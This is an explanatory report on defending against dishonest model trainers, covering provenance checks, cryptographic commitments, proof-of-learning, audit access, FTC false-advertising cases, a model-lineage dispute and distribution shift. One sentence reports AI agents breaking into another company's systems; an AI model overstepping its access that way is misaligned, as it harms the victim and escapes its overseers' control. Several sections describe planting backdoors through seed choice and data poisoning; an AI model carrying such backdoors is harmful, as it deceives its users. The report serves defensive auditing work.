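# Defences against a dishonest model trainer in the machine learning supply chain

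## The parties, the training process and the tools of verification

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the program does well on a set of examples. Many organisations lack the data, hardware or skill to train a model, so they buy or download one and accept the supplier's account of how it was made. The machine learning supply chain consists of the steps and organisations between the raw data and a model in use. Defences against a dishonest trainer are ways to check the supplier's account, ranging from statistical tests on the finished model to cryptographic proofs and special processors.

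*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced the example of a bank that wants a classifier to decide on loan applications but has nobody who can build one. The bank commissions it from an outside company, and the paper studies what such a company could hide. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, here "approve" and "refuse". This one reads the applicant's name, age, income and address and the sum requested. Suppose that the company delivers a file of weights with a written report that lists the loan records it used, names the training method and gives an accuracy of 94 percent. The company is the trainer, the bank is the client, and whoever checks the report is the verifier, which may be the bank itself, an auditor or a regulator.

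The bank can easily check the classifier's reported accuracy by holding back some past applications whose outcomes it knows, running the classifier on them and counting the errors. This makes it hard to lie about accuracy on ordinary applicants, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, but it misses wrong behaviour on rare inputs. It also doesn't verify the rest of the report, since the bank learns very little from a good score about which records went into the classifier or who helped make it.

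### From loan records to loan decisions

The chain starts when the trainer gathers records of past loans, some perhaps from the bank itself and others from public sources or data brokers, then cleans them and puts them into a common format. The bank knows its own records but has to rely on the trainer's account of the rest. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a framework for documenting a model's history from data to deployment, warns that someone can already poison the data at this stage by slipping in examples that push the model towards a particular behaviour.

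Training often happens on machines rented from a cloud provider. Spoczynski and colleagues note that a provider may shorten or skip steps to save money, and the trainer faces the same temptation. The bank sees none of this unless somebody keeps a log and shows it to the bank.

Many trainers fine-tune an existing model, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of examples closer to the task. If the bank's trainer began with a general credit model from another firm, the chain contains an earlier trainer with its own data and methods, and the bank will know of that trainer only if the report names it. A producer may well declare such ingredients inaccurately, which is one of the threats Spoczynski and colleagues consider.

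The trainer publishes the model by uploading it to a hub, a site such as Hugging Face that stores and distributes models. *Sentry* (2025), which describes a system for authenticating model files as they load, lists the places where an attacker could alter the file: on its way to or from the hub, inside a compromised hub, or on the user's own disks. At this stage the bank has the file itself, but it cannot tell by looking whether this is the same file the trainer uploaded.

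The bank can log every application and every decision if it runs the model on its own machines. If it sends the applications to the trainer's servers instead, it sees only the answers, and the trainer could quietly substitute a smaller and cheaper model for the one in the contract.

### How a training run produces the weights

Most of what the report describes happened during training, so it helps to know what a training run is. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, repeats one small calculation:

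$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \, \nabla L(W_{t-1}; B_t)$$

Each training step subtracts the learning rate times the gradient from the model's weights. The batch $B_t$ is a small random selection of the training examples, and the loss $L$ measures how far the model's answers on that batch are from the correct ones. For each weight, the gradient $\nabla L$ is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the weight moves in the opposite direction. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2.0 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2.0 = 0.48.

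Real training runs take many thousands of steps. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) trained a modest image classifier on 50,000 pictures in batches of 128. Each pass through the data took 390 steps, so the full run of 200 passes took 78,000.

The main sources of randomness in training are the starting weights and the order in which examples are grouped into batches. Both come from a random number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. If the data, seed, batch order and settings (learning rate, loss, network design) are fixed, the update rule leads to one final set of weights, apart from tiny differences in hardware arithmetic that build up over a long run. Each step depends on earlier steps only through the current weights. A verifier who has a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from partway through training, can therefore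 start there and repeat only the steps to the next checkpoint.

The training record is the log that makes such repetition possible. In Jia and colleagues' version, it contains the weights at regular intervals, the list of examples in each batch, a short fingerprint of those examples, and the settings. An honest trainer can produce it with little extra work, because trainers commonly save checkpoints anyway.

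Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a secret feature. The proof covers certain simple kinds of network and relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. A report that gives the right data and algorithm but omits the random seed can therefore leave out how a backdoor was planted.

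### Hashes, commitments and proofs

A hash function turns a file of almost any length into a short string called a digest. The *Secure Hash Standard* (2015), from the US standards institute NIST, includes SHA-256, which produces 256-bit digests. Nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given digest, or two different files with the same digest, and any change to a file will almost certainly change its digest. So if the trainer posts the digest of the weights, the bank can hash its download and compare the two digests. A match shows that the bank has the same file the trainer hashed, but not whether the model is good.

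A hash can also serve as a commitment, a short value that fixes a choice so that its owner cannot change it unnoticed later. If the bank worries about the seed, it can use a commitment to choose one jointly with the trainer. The trainer picks a number, appends a long random string, and sends the bank the hash of the two together. The random string prevents the bank from finding the number by trying out candidates. The bank then names its own number, the trainer reveals the original number and string, and the sum of the two numbers becomes the seed. Neither side can steer the result, and a trainer who refuses to reveal its number gives itself away. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a coin-flipping protocol, run among several servers, as one way to take the randomness out of the trainer's hands. The bank still needs a separate check that the trainer uses the agreed seed.

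A Merkle tree lets the trainer commit to a whole dataset and later show that one record belongs to it without handing over the others. The trainer hashes every record, then repeatedly hashes the digests in pairs until a single digest, the root, remains. With eight loan records, the trainer can prove that the third belongs to the set by handing over that record and three digests: that of its neighbour, that of the adjoining pair and that of the other half of the tree. The bank uses these to recompute the root and checks that it matches the one the trainer committed to. For a million records, twenty digests suffice, a total of 640 bytes. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, use such trees for public logs of website certificates, where they also serve to prove that new entries have been added without changing or removing earlier ones. A dishonest log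 operator could still show different trees to different visitors, so the specification treats each log as a trusted third party.

A digital signature shows which party signed a file. The trainer keeps a private key, which alone can produce its valid signatures, and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check them. In the scheme of Jia and colleagues, the trainer encrypts its training record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs the result and publishes it with a time stamp. This stops a rival from copying the record and claiming to have published it first. A signed report assures the bank that the trainer cannot later disown it, but the signature does not show that the report is true.

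A check is complete if an honest trainer passes it, and sound if a dishonest trainer has at most a stated small probability of passing. Suppose a trainer reports that all 10,000 borrowers in the data gave consent, and the verifier asks for 50 consent forms at random. If 1,000 of the forms do not exist, the trainer passes about 0.5% of the time. If only ten do not exist, the trainer passes about 95% of the time. A claim of soundness therefore means little unless it specifies how large a falsehood the check can detect. The check may also fall short of completeness, because an honest trainer who has mislaid a single form will fail if the verifier asks for it.

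A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A small example uses remainders after division by 77. The trainer knows a secret number, 10, and has published 23, the remainder of its square. In each round, the trainer picks a new random number, say 6, and sends 36, the remainder of its square. The verifier tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for the random number or its product with the secret number.

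- If the verifier asks for the random number, it receives 6 and checks that 6² is 36.
- If it asks for the product, it receives 60 and checks that 60² and 36 × 23 leave the same remainder, which is 58 for both.

Someone who knows no square root of 23 can prepare for either question but not for both, so their chance of passing twenty rounds is about one in a million. The verifier sees only random numbers, or the secret masked by a random number. Anyone could find the root by trial when the divisor is 77, so real schemes use divisors hundreds of digits long. A zero-knowledge proof of training has the same structure but must establish a far larger statement, namely that the committed data and a stated algorithm produced the committed weights.

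### What the verifier can see

How a verifier can use these tools depends on what it can access. With queries only (black-box access), the verifier can send inputs to the model and read the outputs. With the weights (white-box access), it can also follow the computation inside the network, compute gradients and train the model further. With the full training record, it also has the data, batch order, settings, seeds and checkpoints.

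The literature does not define white-box access consistently. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, limit it to the model itself and class code, documentation and training data as "outside-the-box" access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, count checkpoints, settings and training data as part of it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the source code and training procedure but usually not the training data. The narrow sense is the useful one here, because a bank that holds the weights very often holds nothing else. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also offers a good way to order the levels of access, by how close they bring an auditor to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, leaving cost aside. A verifier with the full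 training record could in principle rebuild it.

How much an auditor gains from more access depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained thousands of small classifiers and then trained automatic auditors to examine them, varying each auditor's access to the classifier's internals, number of queries and amount of computation. More queries and computation helped more than internal access in estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. Access to the internal layers was decisive in detecting that a developer had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. These are toy models, and other auditing methods might do better with the same resources, but the pattern fits the bank's position. The bank can measure unequal treatment from outside if the model's answers are genuine, but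 it needs internal access when it doubts them.

In practice the trainer usually decides how much the verifier sees. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers can often only query a model, while internal teams may have full access, and that companies have become more restrictive as competition has increased. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists weights, checkpoint histories and records of training runs as separate items that a company may grant or withhold, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun likewise describe investigators who have the weights but not the data. Access can remain limited even after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not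 query the main model involved. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes a standard with three levels of access, from queries with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information, and matches them to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### Three questions to ask of any defence

Anyone who offers the bank a defence should be able to say what the trainer or another attacker may do, what the verifier sees, and what the verifier must trust. The answers differ a good deal even among schemes that sound alike.

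| Scheme | What the attacker may do | What the verifier sees | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sentry* | Alter a model or dataset at any point before it loads into the processor's memory | The file and its signature | The provider that signs, the user who checks, the system that assigns keys |
| Jia and colleagues | Use the final weights, the data and the settings, but not the original random choices, to fake a training record cheaply | The training record, and the data on request | The verifier's honesty, and the difficulty of running training backwards |
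| Spoczynski and colleagues | Tamper with data or models, or misdeclare ingredients, as producer, cloud provider or hub | Signed records of each step | The service that keeps the records, the verifiers and users, the hardware, the keys |

The signature check in the top row would let the bank confirm that the file on its disk is the one the trainer signed, but the check would still pass if the trainer built a fault into the file before signing it. Jia and colleagues designed their scheme against an impostor who wants credit for a model without doing the work, not a trainer who did all the work and tampered only with the seed. The framework of Spoczynski and colleagues does allow for a dishonest producer, but the bank has to rely on the record-keeping service and on processors without known flaws, and the framework does not cover physical attacks on those processors.

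## What a trainer can misreport, and why

A false report is a statement by the trainer about a model's data, training, origin or performance that does not match the facts, whether or not the trainer knows it. A lie is a false report that the trainer knows to be false. If the loan company reports that it trained on 200,000 records, and a faulty script had dropped 5,000 of them, the report is false although nobody lied. A verifier can compare a report with the facts, but can rarely tell from this what the trainer knew.

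Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, consider a trainer who produces weights $W^*$ by training on a dataset $D^*$, then claims to have used a dataset $D$. The report is false if $D \neq D^*$, even if the datasets differ by only one record. Choi and colleagues accept that any check that uses much less compute than retraining will almost certainly miss so small a difference, and they concentrate on reports that are wrong about a substantial fraction of the data.

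### Kinds of false report

The loan classifier can illustrate each kind.

| Kind | What the trainer tells the bank | What the trainer did |
|---|---|---|
| Data used but not declared | The listed loan records were the only data | Added purchased records of people's shopping |
| Data declared but not used | The data included 50,000 loans to rural borrowers | Left those loans out |
| False source, consent, labels or composition | Every borrower consented, and the labels show who repaid | Copied records without asking, and used another lender's guesses as labels |
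| Training steps skipped or altered | Training took 200 passes with the agreed seed | Stopped after 120 passes, or chose its own seed |
| Copied model presented as original | The company trained the classifier from scratch | Fine-tuned a model from a hub |
| Inflated score | The classifier is 94 percent accurate on unseen applications | Trained on the test applications |

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), which proposes a tamper-evident log of a training run, distinguishes two ways a trainer can misreport data it used. In an inclusion attack, the trainer uses data it never declared, such as the questions of a test. In an exclusion attack, it falsely claims to have withheld a particular example. An exclusion attack gives the bank a specific claim to check, whereas in an inclusion attack the bank has to guess which data to ask about.

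Undeclared extra data and missing data need separate entries because a check can detect one and miss the other. Choi and colleagues devised a test for the brief improvement a model shows on examples it has just trained on. If the declared examples show no such improvement, the trainer probably skipped them. Liu and Sharma object that a trainer could use every declared example plus some secret ones, and the declared examples would all still show the improvement.

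The simplest way to hide skipped training steps that Choi and colleagues describe is to make up the checkpoints and hope that the verifier cannot repeat enough of the training to notice. A trainer could even claim that the finished weights were the random starting point, which would leave no training to explain. A verifier therefore has to restrict which starting points it will accept.

Copying is easy to hide in a written description. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* points out that uploaders to open hubs can falsify a model's documentation, and that a model described as "trained from scratch" may be a modified copy. Similar designs are weak evidence of copying because Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral use many of the same building blocks, so tests for copying have to compare the models' weights or behaviour.

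A trainer can report an inflated score without intending to cheat. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model for writing software, explains that public coding tests often come from open-source projects whose code also ends up in training data. OpenAI stopped reporting results on one such test, SWE-bench Verified, after it found that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions from memory. A trainer that gathers code from the web may therefore train on the answers by accident.

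The Cursor team's remedy was a private test built from its engineers' coding sessions. Keeping the tasks private makes leaks much less likely, but the company training the model then both writes and grades the test. The bank has a better option, which is to test the model on the past applications it held back.

### Two cases of false advertising

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, has brought two cases involving claims about training data. The first concerned IntelliVision, a company whose facial recognition software went into home security products. Its website promised "zero gender or racial bias" through training on "millions of faces". The FTC alleged in its December 2024 complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, that the company had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those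 images.

Trainers routinely make variants of training images, for instance by cropping or darkening them. This can raise the number of images into the millions without adding any people. A client who wants to know how well the software works on different faces needs the number of people. IntelliVision's website also mentioned "millions of images", which might have been literally true if variants were counted, but the FTC based its charge on the claim about faces.

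IntelliVision had also told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. NIST, which runs public tests of facial recognition, had ranked the company's algorithms outside the top 100 on one measure, how often the software fails to recognise the same person in two pictures. Outside testing could expose the accuracy claim, but such a ranking doesn't indicate how many people were in the training set.

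Without settling what bias means, Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a seller who claims "zero bias" and leaves the word undefined must be able to support every reasonable reading of it. One such reading is equal error rates across sexes and races. The bank can use the same rule. If the loan company reports "representative" data, the bank can ask it to say what the data represent or to defend every reasonable meaning of the word.

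In the second case, Workado sold subscriptions to a detector of AI-written text for $49 a month. It advertised the detector as 98.3% accurate and trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), the company had neither built nor trained the model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it on Hugging Face. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% was its score on academic text. On other kinds of text, their best result was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of AI-written passages.

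The students had published all of these figures, and anyone who knew which model Workado was using could have looked them up. By not disclosing the model's origin, Workado therefore also made its claims about data and accuracy harder to check. The case also shows how easily a score's meaning can change when it is repeated. In its complaint, the FTC said the detector caught 53 percent of AI-written text, but its press release gave that figure as the detector's accuracy on general text.

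These cases establish less than a court judgment would. The FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law to issue a complaint. Both companies settled, so no judge ruled on the evidence, and under the FTC's *Decision*, IntelliVision neither admits nor denies the allegations. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reported that the agency made the IntelliVision settlement final in January 2025. The Workado settlement became final later that year.

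The two complaints also treat training data differently. A charge against IntelliVision included its claim about "millions of faces". The FTC described Workado's claim about blog posts and Wikipedia, but its only charge against the company concerned accuracy. The FTC barred IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy, bias or spoofing without reliable tests, and imposed a similar rule on Workado, which must also keep its evidence and write to its customers. The agency's summaries of the orders list no specific ban on false statements about training data and no fine for the original claims. Each later violation of its order could cost IntelliVision up to $51,744 and Workado up to $53,088.

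### A dispute over a model's lineage

In March 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI-assisted code editor, released the model Composer 2. The announcement, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), credited the model's gains to "our first continued pretraining run", meaning further training of an existing model on a large body of text. It did not name the existing model, which was Kimi K2.5. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2.5's weights for others to use.

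Accounts differ on who discovered that Cursor's Composer 2 was built on Kimi. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* (2026) credits a developer who intercepted traffic between the editor and Cursor's servers and found Kimi in the model's internal name. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) credits Kimi employees. Cursor confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to mention it "a miss".

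The two sides then disagreed about how much of Composer 2 was Cursor's own. The developer called it "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" (reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts). Lee Robinson of Cursor replied that only about a quarter of the computation had gone into the Kimi base and that Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* partly supports this, since it describes a large round of continued pretraining before the reinforcement learning.

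We have only the company's word for the figure of a quarter, which VentureBeat applies to all the computation behind Composer 2 and The Decoder applies to the pretraining alone. It is also a poor measure of how much of the model's skill came from Kimi. But the model's ancestry is no longer in doubt, because Rush names Kimi K2.5 as the base in *A technical report on Composer 2*, on Cursor's site, and Cursor did the same when it presented the next version, Composer 2.5.

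VentureBeat also asked whether Cursor had met the attribution terms of Kimi's licence. But Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), and described the arrangement as "an authorized commercial partnership" through the hosting company Fireworks AI, so there was no theft. Cursor's announcement misled readers by omitting the model's origin. The evidence for this is unusually good, since Cursor admitted the central fact.

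### How motives change the threat model

The same false report can come from a careless trainer or a hostile one, and the bank would need quite different defences against them. A careless trainer wants the report to be right and will hand over logs, answer questions and correct mistakes. Automatic record-keeping and a check by a second person help a lot against honest error, even if the records would be easy to forge.

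A trainer that discloses selectively makes only true statements but leaves out awkward facts, so checking its statements won't reveal the problem. The bank should instead decide in advance which questions the trainer's report must answer, so that it can notice when an answer is missing. Some disclosure laws work this way. Even a table of scores leaves room for selection. In a footnote to its announcement of Composer 2, Cursor explained that it had averaged five runs of its own model on one test and had used the higher of two available scores for each rival. If it had instead reported its own best run and each rival's lower score without saying so, Composer 2 would have looked better and every number would still have been genuine.

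A trainer may have a legitimate reason for not declaring some data, such as protecting a trade secret. Liu and Sharma's design lets the trainer keep undeclared data private but reveals that some were used. The bank could then decide whether to accept the omission.

A cost-saving trainer cheats because it is cheaper. The bank can deter it with random checks and a penalty, without having to catch it every time. Cheating costs the trainer more than it saves, on average, if

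$$pF > S$$

where $p$ is the chance of being caught, $F$ the penalty and $S$ the saving. Suppose that the full training run costs $1 million, that the trainer saves $200,000 by making up a fifth of the record, and that the contract sets a penalty of $1 million. The bank divides the record into 100 segments, picks one at random and repeats it. If repeating an invented segment always exposes it, the chance of catching the trainer is 20%. The expected penalty is $200,000, so the trainer breaks even. With two segments the chance rises to 36% and the expected penalty to $360,000. The bank has spent about $20,000 on checks that make cheating unprofitable.

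This works only if the trainer cannot predict which segments the bank will pick and the bank can collect the penalty. Neither company in the FTC cases appears to have paid a penalty for its first offence, which suggests that the bank should write the penalty into the contract rather than rely on a regulator.

A trainer seeking reputation wants credit for a better or more original model than it has. Exposure is itself a punishment for such a trainer, so even a modest chance of being caught may deter it. In Cursor's case, that chance seems to have been small. The developer who intercepted the traffic said that Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, and had probably left it open for Composer 2 by mistake. Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

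The impostors that Jia and colleagues had in mind want credit for a model. They gain nothing from a forgery that takes as much computation as training, because they could train a model instead. But a trainer hiding forbidden data may find a forgery worthwhile even if it takes more computation than training. For this reason, Choi and colleagues want a check to withstand anything the trainer can feasibly compute, although they admit that their own methods do not provably achieve this.

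Choi and colleagues assume that the trainer fears being caught. They borrow the term "covert adversary" from cryptography for someone who will lie only if they expect to get away with it. This describes the cost-saver and the reputation-seeker well, but it is a weaker fit for a saboteur, who wants the model to do harm. A saboteur needs to escape detection until the bank starts using the classifier, but may not care about being caught afterwards, particularly if they are beyond the reach of the courts. In that case, the penalty $F$ drops out of the calculation, leaving only $p$.

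A trainer who cheats to save money gains little by skipping one segment in a hundred, but a saboteur may need to alter only one. With two random checks, the bank would find the altered segment 2% of the time, and to find it 95% of the time, the bank would have to repeat 95 of the 100 segments. If the saboteur only chose a convenient random seed, as in the backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, even repeating the whole run would reveal nothing, because every step would be genuine.

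The bank will rarely know which kind of trainer it has. The Decoder thought Cursor had most likely kept quiet to avoid admitting that it could not build a leading model itself, and VentureBeat pointed to Cursor's valuation and the political sensitivity of Chinese technology. Both explanations are plausible, but they are journalists' inferences, and Sanger said the omission was a mistake. The bank would be safer starting from how much harm a bad model could do. It could reasonably plan for carelessness and cost-cutting with a tool that sorts its mail, but it should at least consider sabotage with a classifier that decides on millions of loans.

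Liu and Sharma similarly assume a malicious trainer who controls the training program, data, memory and storage, even though they are mainly worried about undeclared changes and unfair comparisons in research papers, which sounds like a problem of reputation and haste. This trainer cannot break standard cryptography and, in the practical version of the system, cannot copy, alter or imitate the disguised program that authenticates the log. A check that holds against such a trainer will also catch a careless one, though it will usually require more resources.

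### Honest trainers with poisoned data

An outsider can corrupt a model without the trainer's knowledge. Suppose someone slips 500 forged loan records into a public dataset, and a loan company downloads it in good faith and trains a model on it. The company correctly reports the digest of the file it used, but it is mistaken when it reports that the file contains only real repayment histories.

Repeating the training would confirm the first statement but would not test the second. A cryptographic proof that these data produced these weights has the same limit, because the forged records were among the data. Somebody has to examine the records or trace them to their source to catch the outsider.

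A dishonest trainer has more control than an outsider, who can change only the data. The trainer also picks the seed and the settings, and writes the report. A defence that works against an outsider may therefore be worthless against the trainer. For example, a loan company can remove most of an outsider's forgeries by screening its data for suspicious records, but if the company itself is dishonest, it can skip the screening and report that it found nothing.

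The outsider may also be an earlier trainer in the chain. Help Net Security warns that flaws in a poisoned model can pass into the products that other companies build on it. Cursor, which built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, can document its own training but has to rely on Moonshot's account of what went into Kimi K2.5.

A dishonest trainer can exploit this uncertainty by forging the records itself and blaming the data broker. The bank could guard against that by asking the broker for a digest of the file it delivered. If the trainer's copy has the same digest, the trainer did not add the forgeries after delivery, though it might still have known about them when it chose the file.

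## Telling a false report from distribution shift

If the bank's classifier makes more mistakes than the trainer reported, the trainer may have given a false score. Alternatively, the score may be accurate for the people the trainer tested the classifier on, but the bank's applicants may differ from them. A difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it is later used on is called distribution shift. It can arise without any dishonesty, so a dishonest trainer can use it as an excuse.

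### Three kinds of shift

Write $x$ for an application and $y$ for its outcome, repaid or defaulted. A population of applicants is then a probability distribution $P(x, y)$, which splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

The names of the shifts depend on which factor changes and which stays the same.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
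|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$, the mix of applications | $P(y \mid x)$, the chance of each outcome for a given application | The bank opens a branch in a town with many self-employed people, who repay as reliably as similar people elsewhere |
| Label shift | $P(y)$, the share of defaulters | $P(x \mid y)$, what the applications of defaulters and repayers look like | Twice as many future defaulters apply, and they fill in the form as earlier defaulters did |
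| Concept shift | $P(y \mid x)$ | Possibly $P(x)$ | Interest rates rise, and people with the same income and debts default more often |

These categories can overlap. Suppose that 20% of defaulters and 5% of repayers leave the employer's name blank. If 5% of all applicants default, an applicant who leaves it blank has a 17% chance of defaulting. If label shift raises the share of defaulters to 10%, that chance rises to 31%, so $P(y \mid x)$ has changed as well. The terminology also varies. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, use "covariate shift" for a change that alters each input but keeps its label, as when a photograph of a cat gets darker.

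A false report and a shift can each occur without the other:

| | The bank's applicants resemble the trainer's | The bank's applicants differ |
|---|---|---|
| **True report** | The trainer measured 95% and reported it. The bank gets 95%. | The trainer measured 95% and reported it. The bank gets 88%. |
| **False report** | The trainer measured 88% and reported 95%. The bank gets 88%. | The trainer measured 88% and reported 95%. The bank's applicants are easier to judge, and it gets 95%. |

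So a bank that gets the promised score has not confirmed the report, because a lucky shift can hide a false one.

### A report of 95 percent and a measurement of 88

Suppose that the trainer reports 95 percent and the bank measures 88 percent on 1,000 past applications. If the true accuracy on these applicants were 95 percent, the standard error of the bank's measurement, its typical deviation by chance, would be

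$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{1000}} \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7 percentage points. The gap is ten times as large, so the bank can rule out bad luck in its own sample. It should still ask how many cases the trainer used. A trainer that tested on only 50 cases has a standard error of about 3 points, and then a gap of seven points is only about twice the combined error of the two measurements.

Once chance is ruled out, the gap could still come from distribution shift or a false report. Covariate shift alone can produce a reported accuracy of 95% and a measured accuracy of 88%. Suppose the classifier is right about 97% of salaried applicants and 77% of self-employed ones. If 10% of the trainer's test population is self-employed, its accuracy there is 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 77 = 95%. If 45% of the bank's applicants are self-employed, its accuracy at the bank is 0.55 × 97 + 0.45 × 77 = 88%. The bank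 would see the same two numbers if the classifier's accuracy were 88% in both populations and the trainer had made up the 95%.

The bank can tell a false report from distribution shift by testing the classifier on a fresh sample from the population the trainer named. If the report gives the accuracy for personal loans in a national credit register, the bank draws 1,000 of those loans at random and runs the classifier on them. A result near 95 percent means the reported score was right and shift explains the gap. A result near 88 percent means the reported score was wrong for that population. A result in between, say 91 percent, means both contributed.

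Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, split the gap between two honestly measured scores into three terms. With a trainer that may not be honest, the bank needs a fourth, which comes first here:

$$R - A_{S'} = (R - A_S) + (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'})$$

$R$ is the reported accuracy, $A_S$ the accuracy on the trainer's test set, $A_D$ the accuracy over the whole population that the trainer named, $A_{D'}$ the accuracy over the population that the bank samples, and $A_{S'}$ the accuracy on the bank's sample. The difference $R - A_S$ is due to misreporting, $A_S - A_D$ to a flattering test set, $A_D - A_{D'}$ to distribution shift, and $A_{D'} - A_{S'}$ to the bank's sampling error. If the bank samples the named population, $D' = D$ and the shift term is zero. The sampling error is about one percentage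 point, so nearly all of a seven-point gap between $R$ and $A_{S'}$ must then come from misreporting or a flattering test set.

The fresh sample cannot show whether the trainer invented its score or accidentally trained on its test cases, because either would give the bank a wrong figure for the register. To find out, the bank would have to obtain the original test set and run the classifier on it. If the classifier scores 95 percent there, the trainer did at least measure what it reported.

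The bank must draw the fresh sample without the trainer's help, since a trainer that supplies the cases can pick easy ones. It also needs cases that were not in the classifier's training data. The simplest way to get them is to wait for loans made after the trainer has committed to the weights, but a long wait gives the distribution time to shift. Loans from the original period that the trainer never had are better, if the bank can get them. The bank should also run the classifier on its own machines, because a trainer that hosts it could send the test cases to a better model.

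### When the trainer misdescribes the population

The bank draws its fresh sample from the population named in the report, but the trainer may have described that population wrongly. Suppose the trainer tested the model on customers of a lender that accepts only people with good credit, but wrote "applicants nationwide". The bank samples applicants nationwide and gets 88 percent. The claim is false as written, but the trainer can reply, perhaps truthfully, that it measured the score honestly and described the population loosely. A claim about "typical applicants" is even harder to disprove, because nobody can draw a sample from such a vague description. The bank can avoid most of these problems by writing a sampling rule into the contract, such as every hundredth application in a named register between two dates.

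The bank could also check the description directly by comparing the trainer's test cases with its own sample from the named population. But a comparison that would catch any difference needs far too much data. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) cites a known result for records of $n$ yes-or-no answers. Even testing whether all possible records are equally likely takes on the order of $2^{n/2}$ samples, which is about a billion for records of 60 answers. For records with continuous values, no finite number of samples is enough unless the tester can assume something about the population.

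Bun and colleagues make the task feasible by looking only for differences that a simple rule can detect. They fix a family $\mathcal{F}$ of yes-or-no rules, such as small decision trees, and define the distance between populations $P$ and $Q$ as

$$\text{dist}_{\mathcal{F}}(P,Q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left| \mathbf{E}_P[f] - \mathbf{E}_Q[f] \right|$$

This is the largest difference, over all rules in the family, between the share of one population that a rule picks out and the share of the other. For the bank, the rule "self-employed, under 30 and renting" might pick out 4% of the register and 1% of the trainer's test cases. The tester needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ samples to find any difference larger than $\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the family's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of records that its rules can label in every possible way.

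This works well against a careless trainer. A dishonest trainer that knows the family of rules can choose test cases that differ from the register in a way none of those rules detects. It can also hand over different cases from the ones it used. Statistical tests on the finished model may give independent evidence about its training data, but they give little evidence about test cases that the trainer kept out of training.

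### How honest models behave on new data

It would help the bank to know how large a gap an honest trainer might leave. Miller and colleagues measured such gaps for more than 100 question-answering models entered in a public competition on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. They built four new test sets, one each from fresh Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They followed almost exactly the original procedure for choosing passages and writing questions, so that the source of the text was the main difference.

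The new Wikipedia set is a good model for the bank's fresh sample. The team drew 48 articles at random from the same list of 10,000 that SQuAD's creators had used, excluded any in SQuAD's training or development sets, and took the text from around the original date. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how far a model's answer overlaps with a human's. Scores on the new set differed from the official ones by 1.5 points on average, and 95% of the models were within 2.7 points, so years of competition on one test set had not noticeably inflated the official scores.

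On text from other sources, the models did worse:

| Source of the text | Average loss for models | Average loss for humans | Variation that a straight line accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 points | 0.1 points | 97% |
| Reddit | 14.0 points | 2.9 points | about 90% |
| Amazon | 17.4 points | 3.0 points | 89% |

An honest model can therefore lose far more than seven points on text from a new source, although these points measure something different from the bank's. The humans were the paper's authors, and their scores fell only slightly, which suggests that the new questions were not simply harder.

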